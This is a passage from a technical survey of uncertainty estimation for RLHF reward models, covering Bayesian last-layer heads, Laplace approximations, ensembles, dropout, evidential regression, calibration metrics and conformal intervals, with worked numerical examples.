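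V is the matrix Λₙ from a linear regression whose inputs are the feature differences z, with Λ₀ = λI. Given the noise precision τ, the weights in that regression have covariance (τΛₙ)⁻¹, so using V⁻¹ as their covariance amounts to fixing τ at 1.

With ratings, we could estimate τ from the residuals through aₙ and bₙ, but we cannot do this with comparisons. A label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the predicted probability already fixes the noise. Noisier annotators would look the same as smaller reward differences, because both move the choices closer to an even split. The comparisons therefore provide no information to update the Gamma prior, and the result is a Gaussian instead of a Student-t distribution.

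Setting τ to 1 also makes the widths too small. Since σ′ never exceeds 0.25, a comparison carries at most a quarter of the information in a regression row with τ = 1, so in directions with plenty of data, the widths from V are at most about half of those from H. In the example above, V gives 0.10 for both features, while H gives 0.42 and 0.20. The proof by Das and colleagues implies that if margins reach 5, the widths from H can be up to 12 times those from V.

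This matters less for choosing pairs to label, which needs only a ranking. In their test on film reviews with the small language model GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5 per cent of the available comparisons, chosen by V, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 per cent. Their method also beat random selection in a dialogue test, but they had filled that training set with near-ties, which they expected to hurt random selection.

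The scale of the uncertainty estimates matters for intervals but not for rankings. *RewardUQ* multiplies the widths from this head by 0.5, and those from an ensemble of small networks by 2, before computing its bounds. These multipliers are a tuning choice and do not come from the posterior. A developer who wants to interpret the widths as standard deviations should keep the weights.

### A trial with the exact Hessian

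Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, kept them. They built their reward model from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with a head of about 512 parameters. They trained the model as usual, computed the exact Hessian for the head alone, and used the posterior to choose the next comparisons.

For each prompt, the policy wrote several answers. The algorithm took the answer with the highest reward under a random draw from the posterior, then chose a second answer to compare with it, using a coefficient α. At α = 1 the second answer was another with a high predicted score, and at α = 0 it was the one for which the outcome of the comparison was most uncertain. PairRM, an existing reward model, replaced the human annotator.

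After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on test preferences averaged 59.7 per cent over three runs with the best setting, α = 0.5, and 56.1 per cent with randomly chosen pairs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, accuracy was 63.5 per cent with the best setting, α = 1, and 54.9 per cent with randomly chosen pairs.

This is only weak evidence for the value of the variance. In the larger experiment, choosing rivals only by uncertainty gave 58.7 per cent, well below the result for choosing them by score. The random baseline also did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that single runs vary a lot. Cercola and colleagues describe the network below the head as frozen, but in this experiment they also trained its last two layers, about 6 million parameters whose uncertainty the Hessian does not include. They measured accuracy but did not check whether the uncertainty widths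 were the right size.

### The undetermined constant

Comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, which can make the width of a single answer's score uninformative. If every feature vector contains an entry of 1, that entry cancels in every difference z, so the data add nothing to H in that direction. The constant then adds 1/λ to the variance of each answer's reward. With λ = 0.01, this is a standard deviation of 10. If the other features contribute standard deviations of 0.2 for one answer and 2 for another, the totals are 10.0 and 10.2, so the tenfold difference almost disappears.

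Real features may not include an exact constant, but any component that all answers share has the same effect. The remedy is to compute widths for differences, where the shared component cancels, or to subtract an average from the features first. Ono and colleagues describe a version for reinforcement learning, where training raises the probability of answers that score above average. They subtract the average features h̄ of the group from the features h of each answer, so the width is

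s = √((h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄))

If an answer scores A above the average, the posterior probability that its true score is below the average is Φ(−A/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 16 per cent when A equals s.

If training has led the policy to apologise in every answer, subtracting the average features of its current answers removes the apology, so the width cannot reflect it. Subtracting the average features of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt would keep the change in the features.

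*RewardUQ* uses uncentred features for its Bayesian head and bounds a preference by adding the widths of the two answers. This sum is never smaller than the width of the difference, but it can be far larger. For the answers at (1, 3) and (1, 2.9) in the earlier two-feature example, the sum is 1.48, while the width of the difference is 0.025.

Ratings determine the constant, so a model trained on them should include an intercept. Subtracting the training averages from the features and labels has the same effect as an intercept with a flat prior. Leverage then measures how far an answer lies from the average training answer instead of from the origin, plus a small term 1/n for uncertainty in the intercept.

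### Choosing the feature extractor

A neural linear model is a network whose last layer is Bayesian linear regression. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) traces the idea to a 2010 paper by Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal, and credits *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) with reintroducing it.

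Snoek and colleagues wanted to predict which training settings would work best for a neural network. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations. They used a neural linear model instead, whose computation time is linear in the number of observations and cubic only in the number of features. They also had yes-or-no labels for whether a setting was valid, and for these they used logistic regression with a Laplace approximation over the output weights, which is essentially the method now used for reward models.

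They found that features without an upper limit sometimes gave extremely large uncertainty estimates, so they chose a function that keeps each feature between −1 and 1. Llama-style reward models have a partial safeguard, because their final normalisation step keeps the length of the feature vector within a fixed range. An unusual answer's feature vector can still point in a new direction, but it cannot be many times longer than normal.

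For a reward model, the main choice is between the features of a general language model and those of a network already trained on preferences. A linear head can only use distinctions that the features already express, and general features may not separate good answers from bad ones linearly. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a frozen network did considerably better with preference-trained features. But preference training may also remove information needed to recognize unfamiliar answers.

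Preference-trained features create another problem if the head is fit to the same labels as the network. Training has already adjusted φ to fit those labels, so the residuals understate the noise and the posterior counts the same evidence twice. Fitting the head to labels held out from the network's training is safer.

Fine-tuning the network further may improve the features, but it makes Λₙ or H out of date, so it is reasonable to finish training the reward model and freeze it before fitting the Bayesian layer. Neither matrix accounts for uncertainty about the layers below.

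### Setting the prior

For regression on ratings, developers can choose λ by marginal likelihood, as in the two-feature example. Snoek and colleagues instead averaged their predictions over many values of λ, weighted by marginal likelihood. Ober and Rasmussen did the same with 200 samples.

The Laplace approximation has its own version of the formula, which follows from integrating the fitted Gaussian:

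log p(data) ≈ Σ log σ(ŵᵀz) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log|H|

In the example with 98 votes out of 100, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 makes the data about 20 times more probable. The estimated weight for following instructions rises from 2.95 to 3.72, and its standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.64.

*RewardUQ* instead tried λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose among them by accuracy and calibration on held-out comparisons. This requires extra labels, but it tests the widths directly without relying on the model's assumptions. Like the marginal likelihood, though, it provides little information about unfamiliar answers if the held-out ones resemble the training data.

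### Computing cost

The Skywork model in *reward-lens* has 4,096 features and a single linear head. At that size, Λₙ or H has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers doubles the storage but is safer when features are nearly redundant. Saving the features of 60,000 answers takes about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit numbers.

Factorising the matrix takes about 23 billion multiplications and scales with the cube of d, but a developer does this only once per fit. Computing each width then takes O(d²) work, roughly a thousandth of the work of processing one token with an 8-billion-parameter network.

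Keeping the weights σ′ adds little computation. Newton's method uses H at every step, so fitting ŵ might repeat the sum over comparisons ten times, which a modern graphics processor would still finish within minutes. Das and colleagues dropped the weights to save computation, which is useful when new labels keep arriving but matters little for a reward model that has finished training.

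## Other uncertainty heads and how they differ

A Bayesian linear head treats one weight vector as uncertain and the rest of the reward model as known. Other uncertainty heads treat something else as random, such as the whole training run or the reward itself. This choice affects what the reported width means and how much computation the head needs.

### Ensembles of whole reward models

The most common approach is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a pretrained model on identical comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. With K models, the variance of a score is

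u² = (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average of the K rewards. This is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because models that fit the same data can still differ where the data do not determine the score. Some researchers also give each model its own random resample of the data, but Coste and colleagues used all the data for every model because models trained on less performed worse.

Five models give only a rough estimate of the width. If their scores are independent Gaussian draws, the estimated standard deviation has a 95 per cent chance of falling between 0.31 and 1.49 times the true one. The closed-form layer has no sampling error of this kind.

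The undetermined constant in the reward can also make models appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two models agree on every comparison, but one scores every answer 2 points higher. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 1 for every answer. *RewardUQ* prevents this by adding a penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss, which centres the rewards on zero. Measuring disagreement about reward differences also prevents it.

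Fine-tuning five models takes little compute compared with pretraining one, but running five 8-billion-parameter models with 16-bit weights takes 80 gigabytes for the weights instead of 16, and every answer has to pass through all five. To avoid this overhead, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks a lighter method that works with any trained reward model.

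### Ensembles that share a network

An ensemble needs less compute when its members are small heads on one shared feature extractor, because each answer then takes only one pass through the large network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses linear heads and fine-tunes the extractor along with the heads. *RewardUQ* freezes the extractor and trains small nonlinear networks on its features.

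An ensemble of linear heads on frozen features needs something to make the heads differ. The Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so heads trained to convergence on the same data would all have the same weights. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each head's distance from its own random starting point, which keeps the heads different in directions that the data do not constrain.

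If each linear head's starting point is drawn from the prior, and the penalty matches the prior precision Λ₀, the fitted weights have covariance (1/τ)Λₙ⁻¹Λ₀Λₙ⁻¹, while the exact posterior covariance is (1/τ)Λₙ⁻¹. The two agree in directions without data, but the ensemble's covariance is too small elsewhere. In the earlier two-feature example, even an infinitely large ensemble would give a width of 0.005 for prose and 0.125 for code, while the posterior gives 0.05 and 0.25. Adding independent noise of variance 1/τ to each head's copy of the labels removes the discrepancy. An ensemble of linear heads is therefore at best a random approximation to what the closed-form layer computes exactly, so small heads are more useful when they are nonlinear.

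Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network as well. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Members can share one frozen network and each have their own adapters. But the adapters change the features, so scoring an answer takes a separate forward pass for each member. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

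Adapters trained on the same data from the same base model may also be too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a training term that rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) for the ensemble members' combined adapter matrices. This pushes the adapters in different directions, so the reported width depends partly on how strongly the developer weights the term.

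### Dropout at test time

Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this at test time, scores each answer under K random masks and reports the standard deviation of the scores.

The version in *RewardUQ* has no reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly and treats

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

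as the reward. This is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, solved for r. The dropout layer comes just before the layer that predicts the next token, so all K masks can share most of the computation. But the trained model and the reference model both have to process every answer.

Researchers usually interpret the resulting width as epistemic uncertainty, but a linear head shows why this is doubtful. If dropout removes each feature with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, the variance of the score is

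(p / (1 − p)) Σ w_j² φ_j²

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. In the two-feature example, least squares with p = 0.1 gives weights of 0.9 for prose and 1.2 for code. The widths are 0.30 and 0.40, even though prose has 99 labels and code has three. A hundred times as many labels with the same averages would not change either width. The relationship is less simple in a deep network, but the scale of the widths still depends on the dropout rate, which the developer has to choose.

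### A Gaussian over the adapter weights

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply the Laplace approximation to a reward model's LoRA weights. To turn the resulting covariance Σ into a variance for each score, they approximate the network by a linear function of those weights around their trained values θ̂:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

The variance of the score is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. The variance from a Bayesian linear head has the same form, with φ as the gradient. The adapter gradient also covers weights in lower layers, so the variance can include some uncertainty about the features. The approximation is only accurate close to the trained weights.

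The method needs one training run and one more pass over the data to measure the curvature. Each score then requires a gradient as well as a forward pass. Developers also have to approximate the covariance Σ, because storing it exactly is impractical. Rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have about 3.4 million weights, so Σ would have about 12 trillion entries.

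Yang and colleagues also combine their method with an ensemble by averaging the members' rewards as if they were independent. If five members have equal variances, the combined variance is a fifth of a single member's. But the members learned from the same comparisons, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' mean rewards. If the members were instead treated as five equally plausible models, the combined variance would be the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

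### Heads that predict a variance

A mean-variance head has two outputs for each answer, a mean μ and a variance s². Given a rating y, it minimises, up to a constant,

½ log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

The weights have no distribution, so *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) classifies this variance as aleatoric and contrasts it with the epistemic uncertainty from a posterior over weights.

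A mean-variance head avoids one weakness of the Normal-Gamma layer, its single noise level. In the earlier variation on the example, where the prose labels agree exactly and the three code labels are far apart, a head that could fit each group separately would predict a standard deviation of 2.8 for code and close to zero for prose. But it would also predict 2.8 for code if there were 3,000 code labels with the same spread, so the predicted standard deviation does not measure how well the data determine the mean. Where there are no labels, the loss does not constrain the variance.

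Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, adapt this idea to comparisons. Their network outputs a mean and a log standard deviation for each answer, and they treat the two rewards as independent Gaussians. The difference z between them has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and the probability of preferring the first answer is

P = E[σ(z)]

where σ is again the logistic function. This average has no simple formula, so they estimate it from random draws of z. The training loss is −log P for the answer that the annotator preferred.

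The logistic function is concave for positive z and convex for negative z. A wider distribution therefore lowers P when the model ranks the pair correctly and raises P when the model ranks it incorrectly. Training should shrink the widths in the first case and increase them in the second.

However, comparisons provide little information about these widths. If annotators split evenly, equal means fit the data whatever the widths are, because P is then one half. If the votes are uneven, a wider distribution can offset a larger margin. For example, a margin of 1 with no spread and a margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.8 both give a probability of about 73 per cent.

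The published code also differs from the stated objective by averaging log σ(z) over the draws instead of taking the logarithm of the average. Since log σ is concave everywhere, any spread in z increases the coded loss, even for a wrongly ranked pair. At a margin of −1, raising the standard deviation of z from 0 to 2 lowers the intended loss from 1.31 to 1.04 but raises the coded loss to 1.64. If the experiments used this code, training pushed every width towards zero, and the remaining differences may mostly reflect how quickly each one shrank.

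Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation directly as their uncertainty measure, because its importance depends on how far apart the rewards are. They instead measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. For two Gaussians, the overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap measure is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. An answer's uncertainty is its average overlap with other answers. During policy training, these are up to 10,000 recent answers.

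This measure can be low for the answers that over-optimisation favours. Suppose the recent answers all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their overlap with each other is 1. A new answer with mean 6 and standard deviation 3 has an overlap of only 0.31 with them. It therefore gets a much lower uncertainty than a typical answer, although its standard deviation is three times as large. If the policy then produces many such answers, their overlap rises, so the same answer can get a higher uncertainty later in training.

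### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put distributions over both the features and the weights. The reward is

r = θᵀv

where θ describes how strongly each factor is present in an answer and v contains weights shared by all answers. Every entry of both is non-negative and has a Gamma prior, which here has nothing to do with noise precision. Duan and colleagues treat the randomness in θ as aleatoric and the randomness in v as epistemic.

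The posterior has no closed form, so they use variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for a good approximation. They choose Weibull distributions, whose parameters for θ come from a small network applied to the reward model's features. Training maximises

E[log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)] − η · KL(θ) − η · KL(v)

where each KL term measures how far the approximate posterior is from the prior. Ordinary variational inference sets η to 1, but the experiments use 10⁻⁵. For θ, which has a separate prior for every answer, this removes almost all of the prior's influence. The first term averages log σ, so it favours narrow distributions for the same reason as the code for the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model. The KL terms would normally counteract this, but with such a small η they have little effect, so the widths are hard to interpret as posterior uncertainty.

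The design is mainly meant to improve the reward itself. Its sparsity priors push most factors toward zero, which is supposed to stop the reward from relying on superficial features such as length. The extra networks are small compared with the language model, but Duan and colleagues train them together with it. The closed-form layer needs only saved features.

### Deep evidential regression

This method is easy to confuse with the Normal-Gamma layer because it uses the same family of distributions. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a network to output all four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, γ, ν, α and β, separately for each input. The formulas for the prediction then match the conjugate ones:

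| Quantity | Normal-Gamma layer | Evidential regression |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | mₙᵀφ | γ |
| Degrees of freedom | 2aₙ | 2α |
| Squared scale for a new label | (bₙ/aₙ)(1 + h) | (β/α)(1 + 1/ν) |
| Expected noise variance | bₙ/(aₙ − 1) | β/(α − 1) |
| Variance of the reward | bₙh/(aₙ − 1) | β/(ν(α − 1)) |

The parameter ν corresponds to 1/h, the reciprocal of the leverage. In the Normal-Gamma layer, Bayes' rule determines these quantities from the data. In evidential regression, ν and α supposedly represent numbers of "virtual observations", but gradient descent sets them and no step counts the real observations. The training loss is

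−log p(y) + λ|y − γ|(2ν + α)

where p is the Student-t density and λ here is a tuning constant. The second term reduces the claimed evidence where the prediction is wrong. The method needs only one forward pass, and its noise estimate can vary between inputs.

But the labels cannot determine the epistemic part, however many there are. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. For the code answer in the two-feature example, the conjugate formulas correspond to α = 52, β = 13 and ν = 4, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.25. With the same α, setting ν = 100 and β = 16.1 gives the same predictive distribution, up to rounding, and so does setting ν = 0.1 and β = 1.48. The epistemic standard deviation is 0.06 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

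The penalty does not solve this, because it always favours a smaller ν. Whatever the labels are, the loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero and β adjusts to preserve the fit. In practice, training stops before ν gets that low. Meinert and colleagues found that large errors early in training reduced ν fastest, so the final epistemic value depended on how quickly the network had learned each region. In a test where the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, the formula for aleatoric uncertainty gave at most about 0.7, although the total width was approximately right. The method did report more epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, but they concluded that it is a heuristic whose values are meaningful only relative to each other.

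Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to a broader class of evidential methods. They showed that a penalty pulling the outputs towards a fixed distribution can select one solution, but its strength then sets a total "budget" of epistemic uncertainty over the training data. They proposed comparing a method's epistemic uncertainty with how much an ordinary model's predictions vary when it is retrained on new samples of data. The closed-form layer meets this standard if its assumptions hold and its prior is weak. Repeated least-squares fits to fresh labels have covariance (1/τ)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which the posterior covariance approaches as the prior weakens.

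*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies a separate training problem. The network stops learning from examples where α approaches 1 and the reported uncertainty is very high, because the gradient of α vanishes there. The paper adds a loss term that restores the gradient, but this term acts on α and does not help to separate ν from β.

### The designs side by side

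Developers can rescale any of these widths using held-out data, for example with conformal methods, but a single scaling factor cannot change which answers have the widest intervals. In the table, K is the number of ensemble members or dropout masks, and d is the number of features.

| Head | What is random | Uncertainty reported | Training and memory | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | The whole training run | Epistemic | K fine-tuned models | K passes |
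| Small-head ensemble | Heads' starting weights or data | Epistemic, for given features | One large network, K small heads | One pass |
| LoRA ensemble | Adapters and heads | Epistemic | One base network, K sets of adapters | K passes |
| Dropout with DPO | Feature masks | Intended as epistemic | One trained model and one reference model | One pass through each, K final layers |
| Laplace-LoRA | Adapter weights | Epistemic | One training run and an approximate covariance | One pass and a gradient |
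| Mean-variance head | The label or reward | Mainly aleatoric | One training run, one extra output | One pass |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | The reward of each answer | Overlap with other rewards | One training run, one extra output | One pass and up to 10,000 overlaps |
| Non-negative reward model | Factor strengths and shared weights | Intended as both | One training run, small extra networks | One pass, plus draws for a width |
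| Evidential regression | Mean and noise variance for each input | Both, but labels determine only the total | One training run, three extra outputs | One pass |
| Normal-Gamma layer | Head weights and one noise precision | Both, with the same noise for every answer | One fit to saved features, one d × d matrix | One pass and about d² operations |

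## Testing calibration on held-out data

Only labels that were not used in fitting can show whether an uncertainty head's predicted standard deviation is the right size. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) explains that a network fits its training labels more closely than new ones, so a standard deviation that matches its training errors is too small for its test errors. For a Bayesian linear head, the test labels must not have been used to train either the head or the network that produces φ.

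### Tests for ratings

The simplest test is interval coverage. In the Normal-Gamma layer, the central 90 per cent interval for a new label is

mₙᵀφ ± t · √((bₙ/aₙ)(1 + h))

where t is the 95th percentile of the Student-t distribution with 2aₙ degrees of freedom, or about 1.645 with plenty of data. The developer counts how many held-out labels fall inside their intervals. With 1,000 labels the standard error of that share is about one percentage point, so anything from 88 to 92 per cent is consistent with correct intervals.

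The probability integral transform checks all interval levels together. For each held-out label y*, the developer computes

u = F(y*)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the posterior predictive distribution for that answer. In the earlier two-feature example, a prose answer has a predicted reward of 0.99 and a scale of 0.50, so a label of 1.49 gives u = 0.84. If the predictive distributions are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Intervals that are too narrow produce a histogram with peaks at both ends, and intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A slope means that the predictions are systematically too high or too low.

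A model can pass both tests and still be useless. If it ignores the answer and always predicts the average label with the overall spread, its intervals have the right coverage. The log score, −log p(y*), exposes such a model because it also rewards narrow distributions. With a Gaussian predictive distribution of mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

log s + (y* − μ)² / (2s²) + 0.92

If one calibrated model's errors are half as large as another's, its log score is lower by log 2, or 0.69, on average. The score also penalises a standard deviation that is too small more than one that is too large by the same factor. Reporting half the correct standard deviation adds 0.81 to the average score, while reporting double adds 0.32.

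### Tests for preferences

A comparison has only two outcomes, so the developer has to group predictions to check them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and compares each bin with what people chose:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) · |f_m − p_m|

Here |B_m| is the number of comparisons in bin m, n is the total number of comparisons, p_m is the average predicted probability that the first answer wins, and f_m is the share of comparisons in which it does. A bin that holds a tenth of the comparisons, with p_m = 0.80 and f_m = 0.70, adds 0.01 to the sum. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order. Preference data sets list the preferred answer first, so f_m would otherwise be 1 in every bin.

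A reward model that gives every pair a probability of one half has an ECE of zero. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn that binned measures can give good scores to this kind of collapse. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, does not have this flaw. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs, which is the log score for preferences, also avoids it.

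*RewardUQ* extends ECE to intervals. It turns each width into a lower and an upper reward, and then takes the lowest plausible probability that the first answer wins:

p̲ = σ(lower reward of the first answer − upper reward of the second)

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts comparisons by this lower bound and penalises a bin only if its average bound p̲_m is above the observed frequency:

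EBCE = Σ (|B_m|/n) · max(p̲_m − f_m, 0)

The upper bounds give the same value, because each pair appears in both orders. EBCE detects intervals that are too narrow but not intervals that are too wide, since infinitely wide intervals have an error of zero. It also averages over each bin, so it can miss intervals that are wrong for individual pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a bin have a true probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9, and the lower bound is 0.6 for all of them. The observed frequency is about 0.7, so the bin adds nothing to the error, although half the intervals miss the true probability.

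The third measure in *RewardUQ* is a ranking score that combines accuracy and confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let W be the share of pairs ranked correctly, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. Then

RS_α = CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW)

At α = 0, the score depends only on how often correct and incorrect predictions are confident, so a model with poor accuracy can still score well. At α = 1, the score equals CT − CF. The experiments use α = 0.2.

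This score can favour a head that reports no uncertainty. For example, a head might rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly and be confident about half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its mistakes. Its CT is then 0.40, its CF is 0.04, and its score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. Setting every width to zero makes all its predictions confident and raises the score to 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. *RewardUQ* guards against this by considering only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01. But with zero widths EBCE is half of ECE, so a head that reports no uncertainty would still pass if its ECE were under 0.02.

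### Checking the epistemic part

All these tests compare predictions with labels. An epistemic interval gives a plausible range for the unobserved reward behind a label, so held-out labels can check it only indirectly.

When the held-out labels are ratings, label noise hides most errors in the epistemic variance. A reward model with 4,096 features and 60,000 training rows has an average leverage of at most 0.07. For an answer with that leverage, setting the epistemic variance to zero would shrink the predictive scale by only 3 per cent and reduce the coverage of a 90 per cent interval to 88.8 per cent. Detecting that difference would take more than 2,500 held-out labels.

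For comparison data, the difficulty is provably fundamental. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals for the probability behind a yes-or-no label, and requires them to be valid whatever the distribution of the data. One group of annotators might split evenly on every pair, while another would agree unanimously on each pair, with the winner varying unpredictably from pair to pair. If each pair gets only one label, the two data sets look the same. The true probability is one half in the first case and 0 or 1 in the second, so a valid interval has to allow for both cases.

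Barber shows that if no exact input ever recurs, any such interval must also contain the label itself at the stated rate. If the true probability is always one half, a 90 per cent interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, however many labels there are. The Bayesian head reports much shorter intervals because it assumes that rewards are linear in φ. No test on single labels can therefore certify those short intervals without making its own assumption. Otherwise, a developer could report only the intervals that passed and obtain short intervals with the same guarantee, which Barber's result rules out.

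Averaging repeated labels reduces the noise. If 25 people rate the same answer, the noise in their average is a fifth of the noise in one rating. In the two-feature example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is small enough to test the epistemic scale of 0.25 for code. Developers can also use a gold reward model as the truth, but this checks the widths only against that model's scores. Without repeated labels or a gold model, they can group held-out ratings by leverage and see whether the average squared error grows in proportion to 1 + h, as the formula predicts.

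### How the heads compared in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four heads: an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, DPO with 20 dropout masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The base models were general Qwen3 language models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Skywork reward models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

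Settings were chosen using UltraFeedback, and each head was then trained separately on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork data set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). All evaluations used RewardBench, with results averaged over its four categories of chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers did not recommend any one method. The base model mattered more than the choice of head, especially for the two heads on frozen features. With the general Qwen3 models, these heads did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features. Gains shrank as models got larger, partly because confident mistakes did not fall as quickly as accuracy rose.

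The methods had similar calibration errors. ECE was mostly below 0.10 and EBCE mostly below 0.04, though EBCE rose sharply in one case, the small-network ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These similar errors are weak evidence that the interval widths are correct, because EBCE never penalises intervals that are too wide and the Bayesian head used a different interval multiplier from the small-network ensemble.

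The results support a Gaussian posterior over last-layer weights, but they do not test the Normal-Gamma layer. *RewardUQ* uses the Laplace approximation for comparisons as its Bayesian head, with no Gamma prior or noise estimate, so it does not measure coverage of ratings. The study also included no policy training, so none of the test answers came from a policy optimised against these heads.

### Recalibrating with one factor

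If the widths are too small or too large throughout, the simplest correction is to multiply them all by a constant s. Let z_i be the error on held-out label i divided by its predicted standard deviation. With m labels and a Gaussian predictive distribution, the total log score is, up to a constant,

m log s + Σ z_i² / (2s²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s² = (1/m) Σ z_i². *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives this formula and applies it to the two kinds of uncertainty together. If the average squared z is 1.44, every width grows by 20 per cent. The predicted rewards and their ranking stay the same.

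A single factor cannot correct the shape of the distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative, isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. If the stated 95th percentile exceeds only 91 per cent of held-out labels, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.91. The method does not require a Gaussian distribution.

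Neither method corrects the balance between noise and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the noise estimate is right, the epistemic scale is half what it should be, and every held-out answer has a leverage of 0.07. The formula gives s = 1.09, so the epistemic scale grows by 9 per cent instead of doubling. Fitting separate factors for the two terms could solve this, but only if the held-out set contains enough high-leverage answers.

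### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses past errors, rather than an assumed distribution, to set the width of its intervals. In its simplest form, the developer fits the reward model on one set of labels, computes the absolute error on each of n separate calibration labels, and sorts the errors. For 90 per cent coverage with n = 999, the interval extends above and below each new prediction by the 900th smallest error. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard proof. If the new answer and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90 per cent probability of being among the lowest 900.

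The coverage guarantee holds for any measure of error. For the Normal-Gamma layer, a natural choice is the absolute error divided by √((bₙ/aₙ)(1 + h)). This again scales all interval widths by a single factor, but the factor is a percentile of the standardised errors instead of being based on their mean square. The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage can still fail badly on particular kinds of answer.

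Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build intervals that can vary more freely between answers. Their reward model outputs K + 1 quantiles of the rating, from level 0 to level 1. It learns each quantile by minimising the pinball loss, which for level τ and error e = y − q is

τ · max(0, e) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −e)

At τ = 0.9, the quantile loss penalizes a rating above the predicted quantile nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the best prediction is the value that 90 per cent of ratings do not exceed. The median serves as the reward.

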